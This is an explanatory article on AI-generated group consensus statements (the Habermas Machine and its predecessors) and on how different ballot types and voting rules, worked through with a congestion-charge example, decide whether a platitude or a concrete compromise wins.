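Vagueness has also done poorly in a test with a real politician. Simas (2021) studied Kamala Harris's unclear position on health care during the campaign for the 2020 Democratic presidential nomination. Her lack of clarity gave her little or no advantage over two leading rivals, and made some participants less favourable to her relative to Elizabeth Warren. LSE's *How ambiguity on healthcare may have cost Kamala Harris* (2021), a blog post about the experiment, explains why voters might react differently. People who opposed a government-run plan could hope that an unclear Harris would not introduce one. A clear commitment should have been more attractive to people who wanted the plan and were willing to take risks.

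Evidence from actual elections is harder to interpret. *Party Ambiguity and Individual Preferences* (2018) found in election data from eight Western European democracies that people liked more ambiguous parties less. But Tomz and Van Houweling point out that people pay more attention to politicians they already like. A voter may therefore see a party as ambiguous because she dislikes it and has never learned its policies.

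Vague statements did better in other research. Tiemann describes a survey experiment in which about 22,000 people in fourteen European countries read party statements about European integration. Unclear statements could win in many contexts, though their effect depended on the type of unclear language and on what the competing parties offered.

### Does vagueness win votes?

These studies give little support to the idea that people generally prefer vaguer statements. In the experiments with politicians, leaving a limited range of positions open had almost no average effect, and the clearest gains depended on party loyalty. The public consultations showed no reliable benefit either, and the Habermas Machine data suggest that ambiguity may reduce enthusiasm.

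There is much less evidence about outright platitudes. The vague politicians in the American experiment left open only three of seven positions, so voters could still rule out the other four. Tomz and Van Houweling warn that voters might accept this much vagueness but reject politicians who are completely vague. They also examined 489 tax proposals from the 2007–2008 US presidential debates and found that about 2% consisted only of a sweeping goal, such as making the tax system "fairer". Such statements are the closest equivalent to "transport should be fair to everyone", but their experiment did not test them.

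A group can end up with a vague statement even if its voters are indifferent to vagueness, because their votes won't filter out vague drafts. If voters judge drafts mainly by how close each seems to their own views, a vague draft can win whenever the definite ones seem further away. Suppose a generator writes four drafts that seem equally close to everyone's views, and three of them are vague. A vague draft will then win about three times in four, even though nobody prefers vagueness.

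## How does the form of the ballot change which statement wins?

The ballot can also determine whether a vague statement wins. With the ten residents' ratings of the four congestion charge statements unchanged, the platitude P ("transport should be fair to everyone") wins under some ballots and the concrete compromise C (a one-year £5 trial) wins under others.

### The ten residents vote

Suppose the residents use an approval ballot and each accepts every statement she rates 5 or higher. All ten accept P, while only the four supporters of the charge and the two residents who prefer a trial accept C, so P wins by 10 votes to 6. If the residents accept only statements they rate 6 or higher, C still gets six votes but P gets none.

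With cardinal ballots, the organisers have to choose how to combine the scores. C has a higher mean rating than P, at (4 × 6 + 4 × 4 + 2 × 7) ÷ 10 = 5.4 against 5.0, and a higher median, or middle rating, at 6 against 5. C also wins if the organisers multiply the ten ratings, with 6⁴ × 4⁴ × 7², or about 16.3 million, against 5¹⁰, or about 9.8 million. But if they compare only the lowest rating each statement receives, P wins by 5 to 4, because the opponents of the charge give C a 4.

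Ranked ballots can also be counted in several ways. The Borda count gives a statement three points for each first place, two for each second place, one for each third place and none for last. C gets 4 × 2 + 4 × 1 + 2 × 3 = 18 points, and P gets 4 × 1 + 4 × 2 + 2 × 2 = 16. Plurality voting counts only first places, so A (the £10 charge) and B (no charge) tie.

| Ballot and rule | A | B | C | P | Winner |
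|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Approval, 5 or higher | 4 | 4 | 6 | 10 | P |
| Approval, 6 or higher | 4 | 4 | 6 | 0 | C |
| Mean rating | 3.8 | 3.6 | 5.4 | 5.0 | C |
| Median rating | 3 | 2 | 6 | 5 | C |
| Lowest rating | 1 | 1 | 4 | 5 | P |
| Product of ratings | 21,609 | 9,604 | 16.3 million | 9.8 million | C |
| Borda points | 14 | 12 | 18 | 16 | C |
| First places (plurality) | 4 | 4 | 2 | 0 | A and B tie |

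Instant-runoff voting would break the tie between A and B. It repeatedly eliminates the statement with the fewest first places and transfers its ballots to each voter's next remaining choice. P is eliminated first and C second. The two residents who wanted a trial prefer A to B, so A wins by six votes to four. Rules that rely on first places make it hard for platitudes to win, but they can make it just as hard for compromises.

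### What each ballot leaves out

An approval ballot doesn't record whether a voter wants a statement or only tolerates it. A supporter's vote for P, which she rates 5, counts as much as her vote for A, which she rates 7. A statement that everyone mildly accepts therefore gets the highest possible score if the cutoff for approval is low enough. An approval ballot that counted "slightly agree" as acceptance would also fail to record the lower enthusiasm for the Habermas Machine's more ambiguous winners.

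Voters usually choose the cutoff themselves, and no cutoff is obviously correct. *Do Large Language Model Voters Strategize?* (2026), a benchmark of tactical voting by language models, defines a sincere approval ballot as the top half of a voter's ranking. If the residents followed that definition, each would accept two statements, and C and P would tie with six votes each.

An approval vote with a fixed cutoff also depends on how harshly people grade. Suppose the four opponents of the charge rated both C and P one point lower. P would fall below their cutoff of 5, and the approval vote would become a 6–6 tie. The opponents would still prefer P to C by the same amount, so neither C's lead in the mean ratings nor the Borda count would change.

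Ranked ballots avoid the problem of harsh graders, but the strength of people's feelings can't affect the result. If the opponents hated the idea of a trial and gave C a rating of 2 instead of 4, they would still rank it third, so C would still win by 18 points to 16. But C's mean rating would fall to 4.6, so P would win on mean ratings.

Scores do record strength of feeling, which is why C wins under the mean. Each of the four supporters rates C one point above P and each of the four opponents rates it one point below, so these differences cancel. The two residents who prefer a trial decide the result by each rating C two points above P.

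However, scores give more influence to people who spread their ratings widely. If the four opponents expressed the same mild preference by rating P 6 and C 3, P would win by a mean of 5.4 to 5.0. Nobody could tell from the ballots whether the opponents felt more strongly or just used more of the scale.

### Tactical voting

Voters can also misstate their views to get a better result, and on an approval ballot they can do this without reversing any preference, by moving their cutoff. Suppose the residents expect a close race between C and P. Each approves whichever of the two she prefers, along with anything she likes more. Supporters approve A and C, opponents approve B and P, and the other two approve only C. Six residents who merely tolerated P, a platitude, no longer approve it, and C wins with six votes to four for each of the other statements.

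Whether tactical approval helps the compromise depends on which statements people expect to be in contention. If the residents expected a race between A and B, the same tactic would give A six votes, B four, and C and P two each.

When the highest mean rating wins, a single person can change the winner by exaggerating. An opponent who honestly rates P 5 and C 4 could rate them 7 and 1 instead. P's total would rise from 50 to 52 and C's would fall from 54 to 51, so P would win. If all ten residents exaggerated their preferences in this way, C would win again, by 46 to 34, so exaggeration does the most harm here when only some residents do it.

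The median is more resistant. All four opponents could rate C at 1 and P at 7 without changing either median, because the other six residents' ratings determine the middle of each list.

Comparing statements by their lowest ratings, by contrast, gives every person a veto. One supporter of C could make it win by giving P a 1, and one opponent could retaliate by giving C a 1, which would leave all four statements tied.

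Tactical voting can backfire under the Borda count. Three opponents might move C to last place on their ballots, below A, to help P. C would drop to 15 points, but A, the £10 charge that they liked least, would rise from 14 to 17 and win, with P second on 16.

### Training a model for group approval

Early work on training language models from human feedback aimed to please a typical user. In *Fine-tuning language models to find agreement among humans with diverse preferences*, Bakker, Chadwick and colleagues (2022) instead trained a model to win the approval of a particular group. Their system, built at DeepMind, was a predecessor of the Habermas Machine.

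Bakker and colleagues recruited 3,211 people in the UK and put them in groups of four or five. Group members wrote short opinions on questions such as whether to lower speed limits. Chinchilla, a 70-billion-parameter language model, turned these opinions into 16 draft group statements. A reward model predicted how much each member would agree with each draft, and a formula combined the predictions into a score for each draft. Members then rated the draft with the best score from 1 ("strongly disagree") to 7 ("strongly agree").

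The researchers fine-tuned the generator on statements that participants considered well written. They did not select those statements for agreement, because they wanted the drafts to keep expressing a range of positions. The system therefore selected for agreement mainly when it chose among the drafts.

Their formula includes the mean, the product and the lowest rating as special cases. If *uᵢ* is person *i*'s predicted agreement and *n* is the size of the group, a statement's score is

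*W* = [(1/*n*) Σ *uᵢ*^(1−α)]^(1/(1−α)).

The number α sets how much weight the formula gives to the least satisfied people. When α is 0, the score is the mean, which Bakker and colleagues call utilitarian. When α is 1, they replace the formula with the *n*-th root of the product of the ratings, known as Nash welfare. As α grows without limit, the score approaches the lowest rating. They associate this standard with the philosopher John Rawls, who argued for making the worst-off person as well off as possible.

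*Intuitions of Compromise* (2024), which compares people's intuitions about adding and multiplying ratings, explains that adding them can let a small group with very strong opinions dominate. Multiplying them is a more cautious approach, because each extra point counts for less when a person is already satisfied, but it gives less weight to equality than looking only at the lowest rating.

In the congestion charge example, everyone gives the platitude, P, a 5, so it scores 5 at every value of α. The compromise, C, scores 5.40 when α is 0, 5.26 when it is 1, 5.12 when it is 2 and 4.99 when it is 3. P overtakes C only when α reaches about 2.9, so a moderate concern for dissatisfied people would not be enough for P to win. This threshold also depends on how the scale is numbered. If the same seven answers ran from 0 to 6, P would overtake C at about 2.3.

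### What the reward model learned

The formula depends on how strongly people feel, but the reward model's training data contained only limited information about this. According to the appendix to *Fine-tuning language models to find agreement among humans with diverse preferences* (2022), the researchers turned participants' ratings into pairs of statements and trained the model to predict which one a person preferred. They dropped pairs whose ratings differed by one point or less, because this made training faster and the predictions more accurate.

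This procedure would discard the comparison between C and P for eight of the ten residents, the four supporters and the four opponents, because their ratings of the two differ by one point. Only the two residents who prefer a trial would contribute that comparison. The training would also treat a preference of 7 over 5 the same as one of 7 over 1. A large gap between two predicted scores may therefore indicate high confidence about which statement a person prefers, without showing how much she prefers it.

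The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) says that developers usually train on rankings instead of ratings. Even when people report how strongly they prefer one response, developers often keep only which response won.

### Did the choice of formula matter?

Bakker and colleagues tested three versions of the system, which chose drafts by their mean, product or minimum predicted agreement. People's ratings of the statements did not show the expected pattern of each version doing best on its own measure. Contrary to expectation, the only reliable difference was that the version that maximised the mean got higher minimum ratings than the version designed to maximise the minimum.

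They suggest that the statements with the highest mean also tended to please the least satisfied members, so the three formulas favoured similar drafts. This is plausible, since the formulas can give different results only if the list contains drafts that trade one person's satisfaction against another's, as C and P do. Errors by the reward model could also have hidden a difference. The result therefore doesn't show that the choice of formula is harmless when a list contains drafts with such trade-offs.

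Choosing among drafts made more difference than which formula was used. On questions that divided a group, the version that used the mean produced a statement with unanimous support in 40.8% of rounds, compared with 31.9% for the same fine-tuned generator without the selection step. However, unanimous support required only that every member at least "somewhat agree", so a platitude that everyone rated 5 would have counted.

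There is some evidence that the winning statements were more than generic platitudes. Bakker and colleagues sometimes left a participant's opinion out of what they gave the generator, without telling the group. People whose opinions were left out rated the resulting statements about half a point lower on average than the other participants did, though their ratings of the statements' quality did not reliably differ. Leaving out an opinion should have made little difference if the system wrote the same agreeable sentences for everyone. But a statement can be tailored to a group and still be vague, and the researchers did not measure vagueness. They acknowledge not knowing exactly why people preferred the winning statements.

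Some of the published examples have a clear winner. In one, three members of a group opposed a ban on smoking at home, while the fourth wanted smoking banned everywhere. The statement chosen by the mean plainly took the majority's side, supporting a ban in public places but not in the home. The four members rated it 5, 7, 3 and 7. Compared with the statements that three other versions of the system wrote for the group, it had the best mean, median and product of ratings, and the most approvals if a rating of 5 or higher counts as approval. It also tied for the best lowest rating, so the form of the ballot would hardly have mattered.

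In another example, which Bakker and colleagues selected at random from divisive questions, the system copied one participant's argument for subsidising house prices almost word for word. The statement included specific conditions about who should qualify for help. Two examples can't establish how often this happened, but they show that maximising average agreement can produce one side's position rather than a platitude, if that side is large enough.

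### Later systems and the least satisfied person

The Habermas Machine, which replaced this system, also generates 16 drafts but chooses among them by rankings instead of combined scores.

Blair and Larson (2025), in *Generating Fair Consensus Statements with Social Choice on Token-Level MDPs*, again used scores and focused on the least satisfied person. Their system applies this standard while it writes. For each possible next token (a word or piece of a word), it estimates how likely a language model would be to write that token when expressing each participant's opinion. It then searches for text that scores well for the participant it fits worst.

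Blair and Larson explain how this could produce vague text. When a system considers only the next token, every informative option may suit somebody badly, so the system picks a noncommittal one. After "the city should", for instance, "charge" might score badly with opponents, while "consider" offends nobody. Looking several tokens ahead could help, because the system might then find "charge drivers £5 for one year, with exemptions", whose later words make the controversial start more acceptable.

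Their sample statements suggest that looking ahead does not reliably prevent vagueness. On the question of whether we live in a golden age of democracy, the version that looked a few tokens ahead produced a statement describing the state of democracy as "complex and multifaceted". Another version, which used beam search to develop several partial statements at once, produced a statement that we are not living in a golden age. Both were designed to satisfy the least satisfied participant, so the search method, and not only the goal, can affect the resulting statement.

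Beam search did best on the researchers' main measure, which uses a language model's word probabilities to estimate how well a statement suits the least satisfied participant, but the system was designed to optimise a very similar quantity. The researchers also had GPT-4.1 rank statements from six methods on behalf of each participant, and recorded each method's worst ranking. On average, the version that looked a few tokens ahead came last. Beam search came third, behind two versions of a simpler method that generated 10 or 50 complete statements and kept the best. No people rated the new statements, so it is unclear whether either search method would satisfy participants better.

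### Comparisons on generated text

There seems to be no study from 2025 or 2026 in which people voted on the same machine-written group statements using different types of ballot. The closest is an experiment by Chooi and colleagues, who compared several ways of counting the same rankings. They used GPT-5 mini to write 100 statements on each of six political topics and to rank them on behalf of 100 fictional people. They then applied each voting rule to a random sample of 20 statements and 20 voters to choose a winner.

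The researchers scored each winner by how strong a case any group of voters would have for blocking it, with a lower score meaning a weaker case. The strength of the case depends on the group's size and on how many statements all its members preferred to the winner.

| Topic | Borda | Instant-runoff | Plurality | Random choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Abortion | 0.0075 | 0.0203 | 0.0865 | 0.0609 |
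| Electoral College | 0.0023 | 0.0233 | 0.0460 | 0.0108 |
| Healthcare | 0.0005 | 0.0063 | 0.0158 | 0.0082 |
| Policing | 0.0015 | 0.0133 | 0.0268 | 0.0103 |
| Environment | 0.0014 | 0.0086 | 0.0142 | 0.0108 |
| Trust in institutions | 0.0025 | 0.0050 | 0.0128 | 0.0072 |

Borda did best of these rules on every topic, and plurality did worse than picking a statement at random. This fits the congestion charge example, where Borda elects the compromise and plurality favours the two statements that divide residents most. But a low score means only that no group has a strong case for blocking a statement, which could also be true of a platitude. Every rule used rankings, so the experiment cannot show whether approval or score ballots would have changed the results.

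Other studies compare approval with ranked voting, but not on group statements. *Addressing the alignment problem in transportation policy making* (2025) simulates referendums in which language models vote on transport policies using instant-runoff voting and two forms of approval voting. The options are policies with definite values, so none can win by being vague. *Ranked Voting based Self-Consistency of Large Language Models* (2025) applies ranked and approval voting to a model's own answers to questions, such as which English word a jumble of letters spells. Approval voting gave the best results in some cases. These questions have correct answers, so ballots can be judged by how often they find the right one. Group statements have no correct answer, and a comparison of ballots would also need to measure what each winning statement commits the group to.

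## How does the Habermas Machine choose a group statement?

The Habermas Machine chooses a group statement in two stages of ranked voting. The first stage consists of four simulated elections, in which the reward model predicts how each member would rank the drafts. The members then rank the four winners themselves. Both stages use the Schulze method, which compares statements in pairs and can find a winner even when those comparisons contradict one another.

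### From opinions to a statement

*AI can help humans find common ground in democratic deliberation* reports experiments in which groups of about five people considered three questions in an hour, such as "should we lower the voting age to 16?" Each person had five minutes to write an opinion in private, and the opinions averaged 65 words. The members never spoke to one another, and they knew that an algorithm wrote the group statements.

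The generator is a version of Chinchilla, the language model that also wrote the drafts in the system's predecessor. It writes 16 drafts based on the question and everyone's opinions. The reward model, a much smaller version of Chinchilla with 1.4 billion parameters, scores every draft for every member, producing 80 scores for a group of five. The system turns each person's 16 scores into a ranking, and the Schulze method combines the five rankings to pick one draft.

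The system repeats the whole procedure until it has four winning drafts. The members rate how strongly they endorse each one and how good its argument is, then rank all four, and the Schulze method combines their rankings. Chooi and colleagues describe this as voting on two levels. Predicted votes eliminate 60 of the 64 drafts before people vote on the remaining 4.

Each member then writes a short critique of the winner, again in private. The generator uses these critiques, the original opinions and the winning statement to write revised drafts, which go through the same two elections. Finally, the members say whether they prefer the first winner or the winning revision.

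Critiques, unlike rankings, let people ask for substance. If "transport should be fair to everyone" won the first round, a supporter of the congestion charge could complain that the charge is missing. But critiques can also make a statement vaguer. If a statement with a £5 charge won, an opponent might ask for "a modest contribution" instead.

### Training the two models

The developers trained both models on data from 2,473 people, who discussed 1,630 questions in 578 groups. According to *Habermas Machine*, a LessWrong explainer that draws on the article's supplementary materials, the generator learned from its own earlier drafts, but only those that participants gave an average quality score above 5 out of 7. The developers selected these drafts for quality, not agreement, as they had for the predecessor.

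The reward model did learn from agreement. Participants ranked four statements, and each ranking yields six pairs in which the person preferred one statement to the other. The developers fitted a Bradley–Terry model, a standard formula for turning such comparisons into scores. If statements A and B have scores *a* and *b*, the predicted probability that the person prefers A is

1 / (1 + e^(*b* − *a*)).

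A one-point lead means a 73% chance that she prefers A, and a two-point lead means an 88% chance. Here too, a large lead may reflect confidence rather than strong feeling.

The researchers also asked Gemini 1.5 Pro, a much larger general-purpose Google model from 2024, to predict people's rankings without any special training. It did better than chance but worse than the small reward model. The results below come from a system built on a language model from 2022, and newer models might predict rankings better and write different drafts.

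The researchers tested versions of the machine with some components removed to find out which ones mattered. In their later essay, Tessler and colleagues report that the simulated election, which applies a counting rule to participants' predicted preferences, contributed most to the high endorsement.

### How the Schulze method works

Suppose nine voters rank three statements. Four rank them X, Y, Z. Three rank them Y, Z, X, and two rank them Z, X, Y. The Schulze method begins by comparing each pair of statements.

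| Comparison | Votes | Margin |
|---|---|---|
| X beats Y | 6 to 3 | 3 |
| Y beats Z | 7 to 2 | 5 |
| Z beats X | 5 to 4 | 1 |

These victories form a cycle. Every statement loses to one of the others, so there is no Condorcet winner.

The method resolves the cycle by comparing chains of victories. X beats Y and Y beats Z, so a chain runs from X through Y to Z. The strength of a chain is its smallest margin, which is 3 here. For each pair of statements, the method compares the strongest chain in each direction.

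| Pair | Strongest chain in one direction | Strongest chain in the other | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| X and Y | X to Y: 3 | Y to Z to X: 1 | X defeats Y |
| X and Z | X to Y to Z: 3 | Z to X: 1 | X defeats Z |
| Y and Z | Y to Z: 5 | Z to X to Y: 1 | Y defeats Z |

X defeats both of the others and wins, even though five of the nine voters prefer Z to X. In effect, the method sets aside the narrowest majority in the cycle. A statement that beats every other head to head always wins, because no chain leads back to it. Markus Schulze, who devised the method, proved that the chain comparisons can't themselves form a cycle, so at least one statement always remains undefeated.

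The researchers wanted a rule with clone independence, meaning that adding or removing near-identical candidates does not change which kind of candidate wins. Sixteen drafts based on the same opinions are likely to include some similar ones, and the researchers removed only exact duplicates before the vote. Under a rule that counts only first choices, supporters of a position could split their votes among several versions of it.

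The LessWrong explainer gives resistance to tactical voting as a second reason. Nobody casts a ballot in the simulated election, so a person can influence her predicted ranking only through what she writes. Tessler and colleagues acknowledge that the system relies on people describing their views sincerely, and that repeat users might learn to manipulate the result.

Clone independence and resistance to tactics do not protect minorities. If three members of a group of five rank the same statement first, it wins, however much the other two dislike it. This is one reason Chooi and colleagues doubt that the method is suitable for finding common ground.

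### Ties in a group of five

In a group of five, two statements can't tie head to head if everyone gives a full ranking, because five is odd. But a cycle can still leave statements tied overall. Suppose two people rank the statements X, Y, Z, two rank them Y, Z, X, and one ranks them Z, X, Y. X beats Y by one vote, Y beats Z by three, and Z beats X by one. The strongest chains from X to Y and from Y to X both have a strength of 1. Y defeats Z, but nothing defeats X or Y, so they tie.

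With three statements and five full rankings, every cycle ends in a tie. Each ranking matches at most two of the three victories in a cycle and contradicts the rest, so it adds at most 1 to the sum of the three margins. That sum is therefore at most 5. Each margin is an odd number, so at least two of them must be 1, and the method has no single weakest victory to set aside. The nine-voter example avoids this because its margins are 3, 5 and 1. With four statements, some cycles in a group of five have an outright winner.

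The main text of the *Science* article does not specify how the system breaks ties. Schulze proposes drawing a ballot at random and following its order, then drawing further ballots if any statements are still tied. In the five-person example, three of the five ballots put X above Y, so X would have a 60% chance of winning. This kind of tie-break does not depend on what the statements say, so a platitude that tied with a concrete proposal could win by chance.

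### Do people prefer the machine's statements?

In one experiment, the researchers formed 75 groups of six UK residents and randomly chose one member of each to act as a mediator. The mediators were not professionals, but they received training and earned a bonus each time the group preferred their statement to the machine's. The other members compared one statement from the mediator with one from the Habermas Machine and preferred the machine's 56% of the time.

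The machine's statements averaged 126 words and the mediators' averaged 105. Length influenced people's ratings, but the machine's statements still received stronger endorsement after the researchers adjusted for length. A panel of 155 people who had not taken part in the discussions judged the machine's statements to be clearer, more informative, less illogical and better at capturing the majority's view. The panel's ratings showed no reliable difference in how fairly the statements summarised the opinions or whether they included the minority's view.

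The panel's judgement of informativeness is the article's most direct evidence on whether the statements were empty, and it suggests that the machine's statements did not win by being blander than a human mediator's. But the human mediators were amateurs, so both sets of statements could have been fairly vague. The article also reports clarity and informativeness as a single result, so a well-organised paragraph about fairness in transport might score well even if it gave the council no guidance on whether to charge drivers.

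This experiment did not include critiques, so the panel judged only first-round statements. Other participants compared first-round statements with revised ones. In three sets of groups totalling 1,692 people, they preferred the revised winner between 64% and 68% of the time. They might have preferred it only because they had put more effort into it, so the researchers ran another experiment with 245 people. These participants wrote critiques, then ranked statements from a version of the system that had received the critiques above statements from a version that had not.

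Participants therefore judged the statements to be better after critiques, but the rankings don't show whether this was because the revisions added something people wanted or removed something they disliked. The experiments also never tested a deliberately empty statement, which would have shown whether participants ranked the machine's drafts above a platitude on the same question.

A published example about compulsory voting shows that a winning statement can take a side, though one example can't show whether that is typical. The first winning statement acknowledged some benefits of making people vote but mostly opposed it, and suggested that the government should raise turnout without coercion, an idea no participant had mentioned. The second-round statements changed only minor details. By the end, four of the five members agreed that the government should not fine people for not voting,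 while the fifth still disagreed.

### Changes of position

Before and after their discussions, participants rated how much they agreed with a position such as "taxes are too high". The researchers measured a group's agreement as the difference between the percentages of its members on each side. A group that splits three to two scores 20, one that splits four to one scores 60, and a unanimous group scores 100.

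Agreement rose by about eight points on average. In a group of five, one person moving from the minority to the majority adds 40 points, so the average rise is about equal to one such move in every fifth discussion. In the first set of groups, the share of discussions in which everyone was on the same side rose from 22.8% to 38.6%. Majorities gained supporters more often than minorities did, in 29% to 32% of discussions compared with 20% to 26%.

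To test whether reading other people's views was enough to cause this convergence, the researchers had 372 more people rate one another's opinions instead of group statements. Their agreement did not change. The mediation seems to have mattered, although a machine need not have done it, since an exploratory analysis found similar convergence when a human mediator's statement won.

These changes are some evidence that the statements had content, since a sentence that favours no position seems unlikely to bring people closer on a specific one. But people may also have moved because a text presented as the group's view made the majority more visible or put pressure on them to conform, in a way that five separate opinions would not. The position ratings also measure only the direction of people's views, so people who all agree that the minimum wage should rise may still disagree about whether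 it should rise by 10p or by £3.

Participants reported that their view had not changed in 60.3% of cases and had moved closer to the group's in 30.1%. Yet in 66.6% of cases they chose the final group statement over their original opinion as the better expression of their current view. Many people apparently preferred the group statement without having changed their minds, either because it expressed their view better than they had or because it was general enough to fit a view they already held.

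### Measuring the minority's influence

The researchers also tried to measure how much each side contributed to the text. They used a language model that converts a passage into a list of 768 numbers, called an embedding, so that passages with similar meanings get similar numbers. For each question, they embedded a plain yes, such as "Yes, I agree. We should raise taxes", and the corresponding no. They used the line between these two points as a scale for placing every opinion and group statement.

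Positions on this scale had a correlation of 0.64 with participants' ratings, so the scale captured much of what people thought but also missed much. 96% of group statements fell between the most opposed opinions in their group. The researchers then estimated how much weight each statement gave to the minority's opinions. Minorities made up 29% of their groups on average, and their opinions had a weight of 0.29 in first-round statements and 0.36 in revised ones.

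The researchers conclude that the first statement appealed to the majority, the minority objected, and the revision moved towards the minority. This is plausible, but a vaguer revision could produce the same figures. Suppose that supporters of a policy sit at +1 on the scale and opponents, who are the minority, sit at −1. A minority weight of 0.29 puts the first statement at 0.71 − 0.29 = 0.42, and a weight of 0.36 puts the revised one at 0.64 − 0.36 = 0.28. The revised statement is nearer to zero, the midpoint between yes and no. It could have moved there by accepting some of the opponents' demands or by saying less about the policy.

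In the congestion charge example, a one-year £5 trial and "transport should be fair to everyone" might both land near the middle of a scale running from "introduce the charge" to "do not introduce the charge". The platitude would then score as well as the compromise on including the minority, because the analysis measures balance between the two sides and an empty statement can be balanced. Separating the two explanations would require checking whether the revised statements settle as many disputed cases as the originals did.

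### The virtual citizens' assembly

Most participants came from an online recruitment platform, so the researchers repeated the procedure with 200 people who were representative of the UK population in age, gender, ethnicity, region and socioeconomic status. The Sortition Foundation, which recruits people for citizens' assemblies, selected them. They met online for three weekly sessions in April and May 2023, and every group discussed the same nine questions. Unlike a normal citizens' assembly, this one did not hear from experts.

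Endorsement was about as high as in the earlier experiments, and agreement within groups rose again. Because all groups had the same questions, the researchers could also check whether different groups moved in the same direction. They found some evidence of this on five questions.

| Position | Agreed before | Agreed after |
|---|---|---|
| Try to reduce the number of people in prison | 60% | 75% |
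| Make it easier for asylum seekers to enter the UK | 39% | 51% |
| Encourage national pride | 42% | 57% |
| Raise the minimum wage | 77% | 85% |
| Reach net zero emissions | 75% | 80% |

The evidence was strongest for prisons and asylum and marginal for the other three. Views on Brexit did not change. The researchers call this analysis exploratory. With nine questions, one or two weak results could easily be due to chance.

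A shared shift could mean that people found the same arguments convincing, or that the language model was biased in the same direction in every group. The researchers tested whether groups moved towards agreeing with a position when more of their statements favoured it. The relationship was positive but too weak to distinguish from zero, so the test doesn't settle whether the model was biased.

The assembly's results make it more likely that the earlier findings apply to ordinary UK residents. They are weaker evidence on whether the group statements are empty, because the positions people rated were themselves broad. Someone can agree with trying to reduce the prison population without saying whether courts should give shorter sentences or the government should spend more on preventing crime.

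### Larger groups

All of these results come from groups of about five. Tessler and colleagues warn that extending the procedure to large groups while still optimising for endorsement might produce "short, bland statements that say little of substance". In a group of a thousand, almost any specific commitment will bother somebody. It would also be hard to check whether the statement reflected what people wrote.

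They suggest working in stages. A thousand residents could divide into 100 virtual tables of ten, each of which would agree on a statement. The system would then look for common ground among the tables in each cluster of ten, and finally among the ten clusters. Residents could inspect the statements at every stage, which would make the process easier to verify. Nobody has shown that working in stages would prevent bland statements, and it might make them blander. If one table asked for carers to be exempt from the congestion charge, that detail would have to survive two more rounds of selection for agreement among people who had never discussed it.

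### Is consensus the right goal?

Deliberative democracy is the view that political decisions should rest on public argument among equals. Some of its theorists object to the machine's goal, even if its statements are informative. In *Towards Automating Deliberation?*, Palomo Hernández (2025) argues that the design treats agreement as the necessary outcome of deliberation. The process cannot end with the discovery that people's positions are irreconcilable, and it counts as a failure if it doesn't produce a statement the group accepts.

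He considers this a misreading of Habermas. In Habermas's theory, people who deliberate must be open to reaching agreement, because otherwise they are only trying to impose their own position. That openness makes a certain kind of discussion possible, but the discussion may still end in disagreement, and Habermas described consensus as "unattainable". Any result must also remain open to challenge. Volpe (2025), in *Toward an Artificial Deliberation?*, accepts that AI can benefit deliberation but also sees problems with a machine that generates consensus, including the kind of agreement it produces and how morally inclusive that agreement is.

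Palomo Hernández also objects that participants deliberate very little. They act at only four points, twice to write and twice to evaluate, always in private. They never have to defend a view to someone who disagrees, so the machine treats their preferences as something to satisfy, whereas deliberation is supposed to help people work out what their preferences should be. *Computation and Deliberation*, a Communications of the ACM blog post about the experiments, also accepts the statistical findings but argues that AI should strengthen the human and relational side of deliberation.

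He calls the Habermas Machine's idea of fairness utilitarian because it adds up predicted agreement. This criticism fits the machine's predecessor better, since the Habermas Machine combines rankings and has no total to maximise. His claim that the process needs an agreement also needs qualifying, because the Schulze method always picks a winner, even if every member dislikes all four statements. Only the members' endorsement ratings therefore indicate whether they reached agreement.

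The developers answered part of the objection in 2024 by saying that a group statement need not express a single view. People may endorse a statement they don't entirely agree with because they think it came from a fair process. Tessler and colleagues develop this reply in the later essay, without naming Palomo Hernández or Volpe. They define common ground as propositions that people accept for the purposes of a conversation, without necessarily holding them as deep personal beliefs. A statement could set out shared values, or it could list where the group agrees and disagrees, which would give a later discussion its agenda. They add that the machine's statements are proposals, which people can criticise or reject.

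This reply allows for disagreement and suggests a useful alternative to platitudes. "Residents want more buses but disagree about whether drivers should pay for them" gives the council more information than "transport should be fair to everyone", and people on both sides could accept it. But the system has no step that favours the more informative statement. The reward model predicts which statement each person would prefer, and if most people preferred the platitude, the Schulze method would choose it.

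The broader definition of common ground also makes endorsement harder to interpret. A resident might rate a statement highly because she believes it, is willing to accept it for now, or thinks the process treated her fairly. She could have any of these reasons even if the statement settles nothing. The reply also leaves the complaint about private participation largely unanswered. Tessler and colleagues agree that people who never meet may miss the chance to build trust and empathy, though they think privacy can help people be honest. Participants in these experiments could read a summary of the other side's reasons but could not question anyone who held them.

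## Do Condorcet-consistent rules favour bland compromises?

The Schulze method is Condorcet-consistent, so it elects the Condorcet winner whenever there is one. Critics of such rules say they reward blandness. A candidate whom many voters rank second and few rank first can win every head-to-head vote, because each rival's opponents prefer that candidate to the rival. Slatky (2010) makes this argument in *Why the Condorcet criterion is less important than it seems*, written for FairVote, a US organisation that campaigns for instant-runoff voting. He argues that voters may merely dislike the winner less than the others, and that an electoral system should not always fall back on "the least common denominator".

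With group statements, the option that few people dislike could be a concrete compromise or a platitude.

### Head-to-head votes on the congestion charge

The ten residents' ratings decide six contests, and each ends 6 to 4.

| Result | Who votes for the winner |
|---|---|
| C (the £5 trial) beats A (the £10 charge) | Opponents of the charge and the two who prefer a trial |
| C beats B (no charge) | Supporters of the charge and the two who prefer a trial |
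| C beats P (the platitude) | Supporters and the two who prefer a trial |
| P beats A | Opponents and the two who prefer a trial |
| P beats B | Supporters and the two who prefer a trial |
| A beats B | Supporters and the two who prefer a trial |

C is the Condorcet winner, although only two residents rank it first. It fits Slatky's description of a weakly supported winner, but it would give the council a definite policy.

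P comes second. If the generator had not written C, P would have beaten both remaining statements and won. P could also win with C on the ballot. If two supporters of the charge thought the trial's exemptions too generous and rated C a 4, they would prefer P to C. P would then beat C by 6 to 4 and become the Condorcet winner.

### When one side has a majority

If the two residents who preferred a trial join the supporters of the charge, six residents rank the statements A, C, P, B, and four rank them B, P, C, A. A beats every other statement by 6 to 4, so the platitude and the compromise both lose, even though four residents rank A last.

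Chooi and colleagues call the Schulze method "inherently majoritarian". In their hypothetical example, a generator writes 99 neutral statements and one that insults a minority. The insulting statement wins if a slight majority prefers it to the neutral ones.

A majority can keep other statements from winning even if its members disagree on a favourite, because the Schulze method also satisfies the mutual majority criterion. Under this criterion, if more than half the voters prefer every statement in some set to every statement outside it, the winner comes from that set. Six supporters could disagree about whether the charge should be £8 or £10, and one of those two statements would still win as long as all six preferred both to everything else.

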